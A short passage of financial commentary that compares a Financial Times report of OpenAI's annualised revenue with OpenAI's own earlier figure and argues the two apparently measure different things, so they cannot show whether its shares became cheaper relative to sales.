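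It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's sales kept up with its share price. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's net revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of September, up 77% from a year earlier. OpenAI gave a rate of $24 billion in March, so revenue would have doubled in six months. But growth of 77% implies a rate of about $28 billion in September 2025, higher than OpenAI's figure for March 2026. Unless revenue fell over the winter, the Financial Times and OpenAI figures probably measure different things, so dividing the valuations by them would not show whether the shares had become cheaper or more expensive relative to sales.
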